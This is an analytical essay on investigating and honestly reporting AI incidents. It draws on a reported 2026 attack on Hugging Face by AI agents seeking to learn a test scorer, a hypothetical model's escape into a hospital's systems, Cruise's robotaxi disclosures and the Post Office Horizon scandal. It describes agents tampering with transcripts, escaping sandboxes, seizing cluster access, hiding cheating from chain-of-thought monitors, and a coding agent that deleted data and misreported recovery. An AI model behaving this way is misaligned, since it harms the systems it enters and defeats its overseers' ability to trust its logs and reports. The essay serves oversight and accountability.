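Cable and colleagues linked only some of the activity to groups of agents already attributed to OpenAI, so the new date does not show that OpenAI's agents were responsible in March. Mint's headline, *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, is more definite than the article, which says that two of the incidents may have involved a group attributed to OpenAI.

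A week later, the researchers added data from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more failed hacking attempts and aggressive probing of many government sites. They wrote that they had "so far identified no instances in these datasets" of agents obtaining non-public information. A denial that went beyond those datasets would have been false, because an OpenAI agent had taken non-public data from Australia's Medicare portal in June.

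When two groups search separately, the overlap between their results gives a rough idea of how much both missed. In September, one group of researchers listed 18 further websites that OpenAI's agents had apparently used for messages, and another listed 23. If nine sites were on both lists, the second group would have found half of the first group's sites, which suggests that it had found about half of all the sites. The estimated total would be 18 × 23 ÷ 9 = 46. The two lists together would contain 32 different sites, leaving about 14 undiscovered.

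Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find. If both groups relied on the same search engines, they would tend to find the same conspicuous sites and the estimate would be too low.

### What a completeness statement should contain

Every report on an AI incident should state how complete its evidence is, close to the main findings. None of the AI reporting laws described above requires this. The statement should cover:

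1. The records that exist, with their number, dates and systems, including any that nobody searched.
2. The exact search terms or rule that determined which records the investigators read.
3. How the investigators tested the selection, who ran the test, and the result as a count with an interval.
4. Known gaps, such as deleted files, transcripts that break off and channels that nobody recorded.
5. For each claim that something did not happen, how many records the investigators searched, what share of known examples the search detected, and which population the claim covers.

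If the investigators could not run a test, they should say so and give the reason. For Northmere's hospital incident, the statement might read:

> Northmere ran 40,000 agents between February 1 and May 31. It gave us 1,150 transcripts, all from May, which it selected by searching for the hospital's network address. We drew 200 events at random from the hospital's own record of the intrusion and traced 184 to an agent in our set (92 per cent; 95 per cent interval 87 to 95). We searched the May transcripts for attempts to hide the escape and found none. The search detected 14 of 20 examples we had planted, so we may have missed one or two real cases. We could not test February to April, and we cannot say whether the model escaped before May.

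## Testing whether logs, model statements and AI analysis are reliable

Complete evidence can still be wrong. Northmere's investigator might have every transcript from May and still need separate tests to find out whether somebody had altered the logs, whether the model's written reasoning explained its actions, and whether the AI tools she used to read the transcripts had interpreted them correctly.

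### Who could change the log

An investigator should ask who could write to a log and whether an independent record matches it. She should consider everyone who had access at the time, including the agent, any intruder, the staff who responded to the incident and the developer's administrators. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR reviewed after the Hugging Face attack contained falsified entries.

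The developer's own access to the logs matters because the developer usually supplies them. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. On July 6, OpenAI replaced its package server, which erased the messages agents had left there. METR saw only one transcript from before that date, so it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing between June 26 and July 6. Both assurances may be true, but they come from the company under investigation, so METR was right to attribute them to OpenAI.

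The date the attack ended has better support. OpenAI put the last meaningful attack on July 13, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders that day, and METR found that agents had noticed their stolen credentials no longer worked. Hugging Face kept its records on its own systems and had no obvious reason to choose a date that suited OpenAI.

Two records that draw on the same source do not confirm each other. If Northmere's log lists 400 copied files and its dashboard also displays 400, the dashboard may be counting the log entries. The hospital's file server would be a much better check, and the investigator should look for events that appear in only one of the two records. An event found only in Northmere's log may have been invented, and one found only in the hospital's records may have been left out of the log. A mismatch might also be innocent, for instance if the hospital's server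 counts each part of a large file separately. Tamper-evident storage can't replace this comparison, because it preserves false entries as well as true ones.

### What a chain of thought can show about motive

A log can show that an agent broke into a server, but the agent's chain of thought is often the only direct evidence of why it did so. During the attack, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If OpenAI had claimed that this agent misunderstood its limits, that sentence would have been strong evidence against the claim.

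The absence of a motive from a model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

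Models could easily use those hints without writing anything down. In August 2025 METR tried hints that a model could use only by working through several steps, and found that the models almost always revealed that they were using them. An attack that takes days of planning is therefore likely to leave traces in the chain of thought. But a general tendency, such as trusting messages from other agents, might influence every step without being mentioned there.

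Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. METR understands that OpenAI tries to avoid doing either, but its inquiry did not cover training.

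Current models seem to find it difficult to disguise their reasoning deliberately. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about the wording of their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these instructions 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent when the instructions concerned its final answer. This is reassuring about that model, but it is little evidence about an unreleased model that nobody outside the developer can test.

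### How firm is METR's finding about motive?

METR bases its view that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer partly on a classification by AI models of the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The models classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30 per cent.

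These figures support METR's view less strongly than they appear to, because METR did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want another agent's transcript because it contained a solution or because it revealed how the scorer worked. The agents' ability to produce the answers themselves is better evidence.

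An investigator can also compare an agent's stated motive with what it did next. One of the main organisers of the attack wrote that it hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. After other agents looked for a connection and found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which fits that motive. But its transcript ended shortly afterwards, so it might just have run out of budget.

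### Asking the model afterwards

A model's later explanation is usually worse evidence than its reasoning at the time. A fresh copy of the model has no memory of the incident, so it can only read the transcript and suggest a plausible reason, as an outsider would. Even in the same conversation, the model may not be able to report how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of its network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

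A model's explanation can also be wrong about simple facts. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and told him he could not restore it. He tried anyway and got the data back. Investigators can use such answers as leads, but a report should not present them as a confession or proof of innocence.

### When AI models read the evidence

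METR's transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 200 hours to read four million tokens, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check properly in six days.

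METR caught several serious mistakes in the AI analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten results, but only three to six were genuine.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described the code so that it looked harmless. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission, even though those agents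 were accomplices and their approval did not make it legitimate.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since it powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed such a lie. Relying on a model under investigation to analyse the evidence is a problem even if the model turns out to be honest.

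METR thought that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But its researchers lacked that time, and without AI help they could have examined only a small part of the evidence. The sensible response is to measure how often the AI analysis is wrong.

Criminal investigators will soon face the same difficulty. British police plan to pilot AI tools that summarise evidence and hope to extend them to all forces in 2027, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. In a fraud case like the hypothetical one in Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box*, an AI system might find every email containing "scheme" or "fake" but miss a dull one whose importance to the defence is clear only in context.

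### Checking the AI analysts

The simplest remedy is to use a model that was not involved in the incident, preferably from another developer. But OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. An investigator could instead run a freely downloadable model on the developer's computers. That model might be less capable, so she should use it to check the first model's important findings rather than to replace it.

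Blind double review means that two reviewers classify the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose each reviewer flags 10 of 200 transcripts as deceptive, but only two are on both lists. They agree on 184 transcripts, or 92 per cent, mostly because both left the ordinary ones unflagged. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

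κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' observed agreement is 0.92 and chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so Cohen's κ is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Two copies of the same model could score close to 1 by making the same mistakes, so at least one reviewer should be a person or a different model.

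Planted examples give the detection rate, as in any other search. The investigator should also plant innocent cases that look suspicious, to measure false alarms. With both error rates, she can correct a count:

true share ≈ (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If an AI analyst flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, detects 60 per cent of deceptive ones and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the others, the true share of deceptive transcripts is about (0.05 − 0.04) ÷ (0.60 − 0.04), or 1.8 per cent. That is about 18 transcripts, of which the analyst would have found about 11. This estimate depends on a detection rate measured on planted cases, which may be easier to spot than real deception.

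People should also read a random sample themselves, including material the AI analysts considered unimportant. Since nobody can read many complete transcripts of this length, the sample could consist of passages, with surrounding text available for context. The report should then give the error rates for each important search and define what counted as a match, because the definition can greatly change the result. METR estimated that at least 20 per cent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, but its earlier, looser criteria had given about 50 per cent.

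### How American courts test machine evidence

US federal courts assess whether an item is genuine separately from whether an expert's conclusion is reliable. The rules below are in force, except Rule 707.

| Federal Rule of Evidence | What it requires | What Northmere would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 901 | Enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims | Have an engineer explain how the system recorded the May log |
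| 902(13) and 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate for an electronic record or copy, in place of a live witness | Certify how the system produces logs, or that the copy's hash matches the original's |
| 702 | Expert testimony based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied | Have its expert justify the method used to count deceptive transcripts |
| 707 (proposed) | The same reliability tests for machine output offered without an expert | Justify an AI analyst's count even if no expert presents it |

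The standard for authentication is low. Under Rule 901, the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find that this is Northmere's log from May, and the jury can still decide that the entries are wrong. A certificate under Rule 902 lets Northmere authenticate the log without sending a witness, but the hospital can challenge the certificate and object to the log on other grounds.

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authenticity and reliability by letting a party authenticate a machine's output with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a 2025 memo, prepared for the judges and lawyers who advise on the rules, that discusses this criticism. The memo warned that abolishing the provision could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

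In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to assess the reliability of an expert's method by considering whether anyone had tested it, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it went wrong, whether standards controlled its use, and whether experts generally accepted it. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has expressly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions. An expert who relied on an AI analyst with no measured error rate would have difficulty defending that method under questioning.

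But Rule 702 covers testimony by a witness. If Northmere offered, without a witness, an AI model's finding that none of its transcripts contained deception, it is less clear which reliability test would apply. Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap by applying Rule 702's conditions to machine-generated evidence that would have to meet them if it came from a human witness, according to the text in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The rule would exempt basic scientific instruments.

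The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the draft was too broad because "machine-generated evidence", read literally, covers a computer printout. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to present AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of "machine-generated evidence". That wording would suit AI investigations better, because it would distinguish a timestamp in a log from a model's conclusion that an agent was being deceptive.

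Rule 707 is not law, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the advisory committee on evidence rules chose in May 2026 not to advance the rule. In June, the committee above it sent the draft back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

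The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on that draft and on draft Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes. Under Rule 901(c), a party would first have to produce some evidence that AI had fabricated an item. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not genuine, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

### The Post Office and Horizon

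English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 because sound prosecutions could fail on technical grounds. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the repeal.

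The Post Office was then about to introduce Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, across its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence (Mayer Brown, 2025).

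Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults before her trial on a charge of stealing about £74,000. On October 8, 2010, three days before the trial began, a Post Office lawyer received an email with a document about a bug that had affected the accounts of dozens of branches. Misra's lawyers did not get the document in time for her trial. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The public inquiry examined the email many years later.

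About 550 subpostmasters later brought a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. Fujitsu had kept a "Known Error Log" of Horizon's faults, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found, contrary to the Post Office's position, that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

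In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had failed to investigate or disclose them properly. Three other appeals failed because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution's case. The judgment also described advice from 2013 in which a barrister told the Post Office that its expert witness from Fujitsu had not disclosed bugs he knew about. The barrister separately recorded hearing of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems.

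An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions on May 24, 2024. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams concluded that Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the early Horizon system could make errors, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

### The state of English reform

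The presumption remained in place after the scandal. Between January and April 2025, the government asked for views on changing it. The official website still lists the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) as a closed call for evidence, without an outcome. In March 2026, peers debated a proposal to require evidence of reliability. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said he had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He welcomed her engagement but complained that this would leave the presumption in place.

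The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included possible rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. Such rules would be a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption.

The Ministry of Justice attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. DIGIT reports that the ministry also accepted that a change could help defendants challenge computer evidence. The Post Office did breach its existing duty as a prosecutor to disclose evidence. But the presumption made the breach more damaging, because a defendant can usually rebut it only with evidence from inside the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out. Misra, for example, needed bug reports held by the Post Office to cast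 doubt on Horizon.

Simply restoring section 69 would bring back the problem that led Parliament to repeal it, because prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every phone that had received a text message. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the government's questions, instead proposed three levels of scrutiny, for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technology and simpler regulated devices. An AI analyst's opinion would presumably fall under the first level. Having three levels is more practical than applying one test to everything, although courts would spend time on arguments about which level applied to a system.

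### When a developer vouches for its own logs

The closest parallel to Horizon would be Northmere using its own logs to accuse the contractor of steering the model into the hospital's systems. But a developer publishing an incident report does not have the Post Office's power to prosecute, and Horizon does not show that AI developers' logs are usually wrong.

Northmere could not settle a dispute about one entry in those logs by showing that 99.99 per cent of its entries are accurate. For example, 10,000 branches that each produce 12 monthly accounts would produce 120,000 in all. If a software fault created a false shortfall in 12 of them and theft created a real one in another 12, the software would be right in 99.99 per cent of accounts. But an investigator would look at the shortfalls rather than a random selection of accounts, and half of the people with shortfalls would be innocent.

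Northmere should therefore give the contractor the disputed entries, the list of known faults in its logging system, and the names or roles of everyone who could have changed the records. It should also let an outsider compare the entries with the hospital's logs. If no independent record exists, Northmere should state in its report that the accusation depends on its own logs.

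## Writing an incident report that does not mislead

A developer with complete and reliable evidence can still mislead readers without writing a false sentence. Northmere could truthfully report that its model escaped in May and that staff stopped it, but leave out the February escape. American law has rules on several ways of selecting facts that mislead readers. Most apply to companies that sell securities or to parties in lawsuits, but they are useful to anyone writing about an AI incident.

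### Half-truths and silence

A half-truth is a statement that is accurate but misleading because it omits something important. Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), forbids statements of this kind, made in connection with buying or selling securities, if the fact they omit is material.

The U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that the rule does not cover every omission. Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 a UN agency adopted a sulphur limit of 0.5 per cent for ship fuel by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41 per cent. An investor sued, arguing that a separate SEC rule had required Macquarie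 to disclose known trends of this kind.

The Court unanimously held that breaking a disclosure rule is not enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. When the case returned to the appeals court, that court noted in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie* that the investor had also alleged half-truths.

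If Northmere is selling shares and publishes nothing about the February escape, its silence is a pure omission. If it writes that "strict network controls keep our test models off the internet", the escape makes that statement a half-truth. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore decide to write less. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring specific facts. Earlier similar events would be a good addition to the short forms that American states use for AI incidents.

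Opinions can also be half-truths. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company had stated, in a document registering shares for sale, that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court said that such an opinion can mislead investors if the company omits facts about its basis, such as the fact that it never consulted a lawyer, that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. But a company does not have to mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, leaving out the junior lawyer's view would not make the opinion misleading.

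California's SB 53 forbids frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A misleading account of a smaller incident may fall outside this rule.

### Quotations and summaries

When a party in a US federal trial uses part of a statement, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets the opponent require any other part that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time. If Northmere quoted the words "the test environment is ready" from an engineer's email, the hospital could require the next words to be included, "once somebody fixes the network rule". Since December 2023 the rule has also covered unrecorded conversations.

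Rule 1006 lets a party present a summary of records that are too bulky to examine conveniently in court. The party must make the originals or copies available to the other side. Northmere could show the jury a chart of what its model did across 1,150 transcripts, but the hospital's lawyers would be entitled to check it against the transcripts.

Both rules rely on an opponent who can see the underlying records. Someone reading an incident report on a company's website has neither the rest of the email nor the transcripts, so the company has to supply the missing context without being asked.

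### Cruise and the video that was supposed to speak for itself

At about 9.29 pm on October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what staff had told the authorities. Its lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services in the state.

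By the lawyers' account, Cruise's director of systems integrity raised the dragging at 3.45 the next morning, in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where the dragging was discussed. At 6.28 staff received a link to a 45-second, nine-camera video that showed it. Senior leaders discussed it at 6.45. All of this happened before Cruise briefed any of the officials in the table below, including those from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

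| Audience | What Cruise showed them | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, October 3 | A 21-second clip that ended at about the moment the taxi hit her | Nothing; it said that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately" |
| NHTSA, October 3 | The full video, which kept failing; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | Nothing |
| DMV, October 3 | Probably the full video, with connection problems; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Nothing |
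| City transport, police and fire officials, October 3 | The full video, several times | It confirmed the dragging when they asked |
| CPUC, October 3 | Nothing; Cruise's caller says he offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst says he did not | Nothing |
| CPUC, October 19 | The full video | In writing, that the taxi had pulled over, but not that it had dragged her |

Cruise's staff planned to play the video and answer any questions. According to notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". But nobody mentioned the dragging at the meeting. The presenter's home internet connection was poor, and at least two participants recalled that he paused the video after the impact and never restarted it.

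Someone at the meeting said that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. The speaker probably meant during the rescue, but an official who had missed the end of the video could easily have concluded that the taxi had never moved with her underneath. The remark was in effect a half-truth, even if nobody intended it to mislead.

The video did inform the city officials, who watched it without interruption and asked for replays. This is the best argument for Cruise's approach, but the approach depended on a good connection and on officials being able to watch disturbing footage. Some Cruise staff recalled that DMV officials had looked away in shock. A regulator should not have to rely on those conditions to learn what Cruise could have told it in one sentence.

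Cruise had no such excuse for its written reports. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's first report, on October 3, ended with the collision. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging, but the lawyer who had called the movement the biggest issue shared responsibility for approving the draft. The second report repeated the account and stated that there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, in early November, after GM urged it to.

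The "complete stop" line began as an honest mistake, because the staff who drafted it shortly after midnight did not know that the taxi had moved again. Staff kept giving it to reporters that afternoon, even though senior members of the communications team knew by then that it was wrong. One employee told the lawyers that leaders had decided against changing a published statement because they would "lose credibility", but they lost far more credibility by leaving it uncorrected.

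### What Cruise's omissions cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing both the danger to pedestrians and the failure to disclose the dragging. Its order said that the omission hindered its ability to assess whether the cars were safe. The company also faced financial penalties:

| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500, after Cruise had offered $75,000 |
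| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 |

These add up to about $2.1 million, which was probably a small loss compared with the suspension. Cruise also announced that nine people had left in December because of its poor response, and that its chief executive, chief product officer and head of communications had left too. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, but S&P Global reports that GM blamed the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market.

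The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence "reviewed to date" did not establish that Cruise staff had intended to mislead regulators. That conclusion became harder to accept ten months later, when Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

But the firm had given readers good reasons to be cautious. It disclosed that it had interviewed no regulators, that it was still reviewing documents, and that a forensic examination could not determine which video the DMV had seen. It also included evidence against its own conclusions. One Cruise employee at the DMV meeting agreed with the DMV that the full video had not been shown, and others had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved officials had not noticed the dragging.

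### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face each published a long account of the July 2026 attack. The comparison below draws on Forlini, who read them for Fortune, and on METR.

| | OpenAI | METR | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 26 | August 26 | July 29 |
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages | A few pages shorter than OpenAI's |
| Main subject | Events before, during and after the attack, and OpenAI's monitoring and planned changes | What the agents did and why, mostly from July 7 to 13 | How the intruders got into its systems |
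| Evidence it prints | Almost entirely prose, with a timeline at the end | Agents' messages and passages of their reasoning | Code and evidence from its systems |

OpenAI's report contains information that the other organisations were poorly placed to provide. For example, it says that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training", a subject METR's terms excluded. It also says that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 per cent. OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, which a company trying only to protect itself would have left out.

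Forlini found that the report did not include the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, or the messages the agents had left for each other. OpenAI's staff had already shown some of those messages at Black Hat, a security conference, but the report contained only a hypothetical example of one. METR's report provides some of what was missing.

The prompt is the most important of the three, because readers need it to judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay within their task. Publishing it might even help OpenAI, since one agent reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, which suggests that the instructions set some limit.

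From July 13 to 19, agents then used a series of exploits to gain full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Neither August report says much about this. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI discussed it only briefly and that it was outside METR's scope. The article quotes Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, who wrote that public evidence could not rule out that agents had copied their own weights out of the company, though he doubted they had. If OpenAI has evidence that they did not, publishing it would reassure people more than a longer account of the attack on Hugging Face.

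METR's finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked also led the Platformer article's author to withdraw his earlier reports that they had broken in to steal the test's answers. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of starting the message board on July 8, about three days before hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face.

### Error, reasonable withholding or misleading omission?

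OpenAI's first explanation of the motive was probably an honest error. The company published it on July 21, one day after discovering that its own agents were responsible, and stealing answers is an obvious reason to attack a site that might hold them. OpenAI should have called the explanation a preliminary guess. Such an error becomes misleading if the company keeps repeating it after learning it was wrong, as Cruise did with the "complete stop".

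Withholding information is reasonable when the writer has a good reason, tells readers what kind is missing, and does not mislead them. The marked paraphrases in METR's report are a good example, because readers could see where the agents' original words had been replaced.

An omission is misleading when the writer knows, or should know, that readers will draw a false conclusion without the missing fact. Cruise's clip for reporters was misleading by this standard. It accurately showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, which corrected false news stories, but it gave viewers no indication that the taxi had dragged her.

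The missing prompt is harder to classify. OpenAI did not claim to have published it, and its absence does not make anything in the report clearly false. But OpenAI gave no reason for leaving it out and did not answer Forlini's question about it. It is fairer to call the omission unexplained than misleading, at least until somebody shows that the prompt contradicts OpenAI's account.

### A structure for the report

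No AI reporting law described above requires a report in this form, but a full incident report should contain the following:

1. The known facts, with times and sources, beginning with the harm. The most damaging facts belong on the first page, because few people get further. Luu, who published notes on the Cruise report, read five news stories about it and thought that the authors of four had probably not read it.
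2. Inferences, each with its basis and the writer's confidence in it. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts and added that the true number was probably somewhat higher, because its search had missed some.
3. Evidence against the main conclusions, including disagreement among the investigators or witnesses.
4. Earlier similar events and near misses, with who knew about them and what they did.
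5. What nobody examined, such as particular dates, systems or witnesses, together with a completeness statement.
6. Redactions by category. "We removed 14 names to protect patients, two paragraphs about a flaw that the software's maker has not fixed, and one figure that is a trade secret" is much more informative than "we removed sensitive information".
7. Corrections, each with its date, the old wording, the new wording and the reason.

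The developer should put a correction at the top of the original page and send it to everyone who received the original. Quietly replacing the text would leave earlier readers with the wrong facts and could make an honest mistake look like a cover-up.

An early notice filed to meet a legal deadline can be much shorter, but it should still separate facts from guesses. If the developer is unsure whether an earlier event was similar, it can describe the event in a sentence and explain why it is unsure.

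### Rewriting a misleading paragraph

Suppose Northmere publishes this account of the hospital incident:

> In May, one of our models accessed an external server during security testing. An automatic alert let our staff stop it. We have found no evidence that anyone misused personal data. We believe a contractor's instructions caused the incident, and we have fixed the network fault that made it possible.

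Assume that every sentence is true and that Northmere sincerely holds the belief about the contractor. A fair version would read:

> On May 14 our model escaped from a test environment and entered a hospital's file server. It was there from 02:11 to 11:10 and copied about 400 files, including 130 patient records. An automatic alert reached our staff at 10:30. We do not know whether anyone else has obtained the files, because we have not finished checking the online account where the model stored them. The contractor running the test may have encouraged the escape, but the model had started looking for a way out before his first message. The same model escaped from a similar environment in February. An engineer warned her managers, who took no action. We have corrected the network rule that let the model out in May, but we have not checked our other test environments.

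| Original wording | What changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "accessed an external server" | The new version mentions the hospital and the copied files | "Accessed" could mean opening a web page, and patients need to know that this concerns them |
| "An automatic alert enabled our staff to stop it" | It gives the times | The original suggests that the monitoring worked well, but the model had been inside for more than eight hours before the alert |
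| "no evidence that anyone misused personal data" | It states what Northmere has not checked | A company that has hardly looked can truthfully say that it found nothing |
| "We believe that a contractor's instructions caused the incident" | It presents this as a possibility and adds the evidence against it | As in *Omnicare*, readers would assume that Northmere knew of nothing that seriously undermined its opinion |
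| "we have corrected the network fault" | It limits the claim to one rule and mentions the unchecked environments | Readers might otherwise assume that the model could not escape again |
| Nothing about February | It adds the earlier escape and the warning | Without them, the May escape looks like an accident that nobody could have foreseen |

The order of the facts also matters. Even if Northmere kept every fact in the new version, it could mislead hurried readers by opening with three paragraphs about its improved safeguards.

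### Security and privacy

Publishing every detail can help attackers and expose the people an incident has already harmed. Cruise's staff said the chief executive wanted to shorten the clip for reporters partly to avoid showing the woman's injuries. That was a good reason to withhold the footage, but Cruise could have told reporters about the dragging without showing it.

AI developers can usually make the same distinction. Northmere can say that its model exploited a flaw in file-sharing software and leave out the commands the model used. It can give the public the number of patient records, the hospital the list of files, and the software's maker the technical details.

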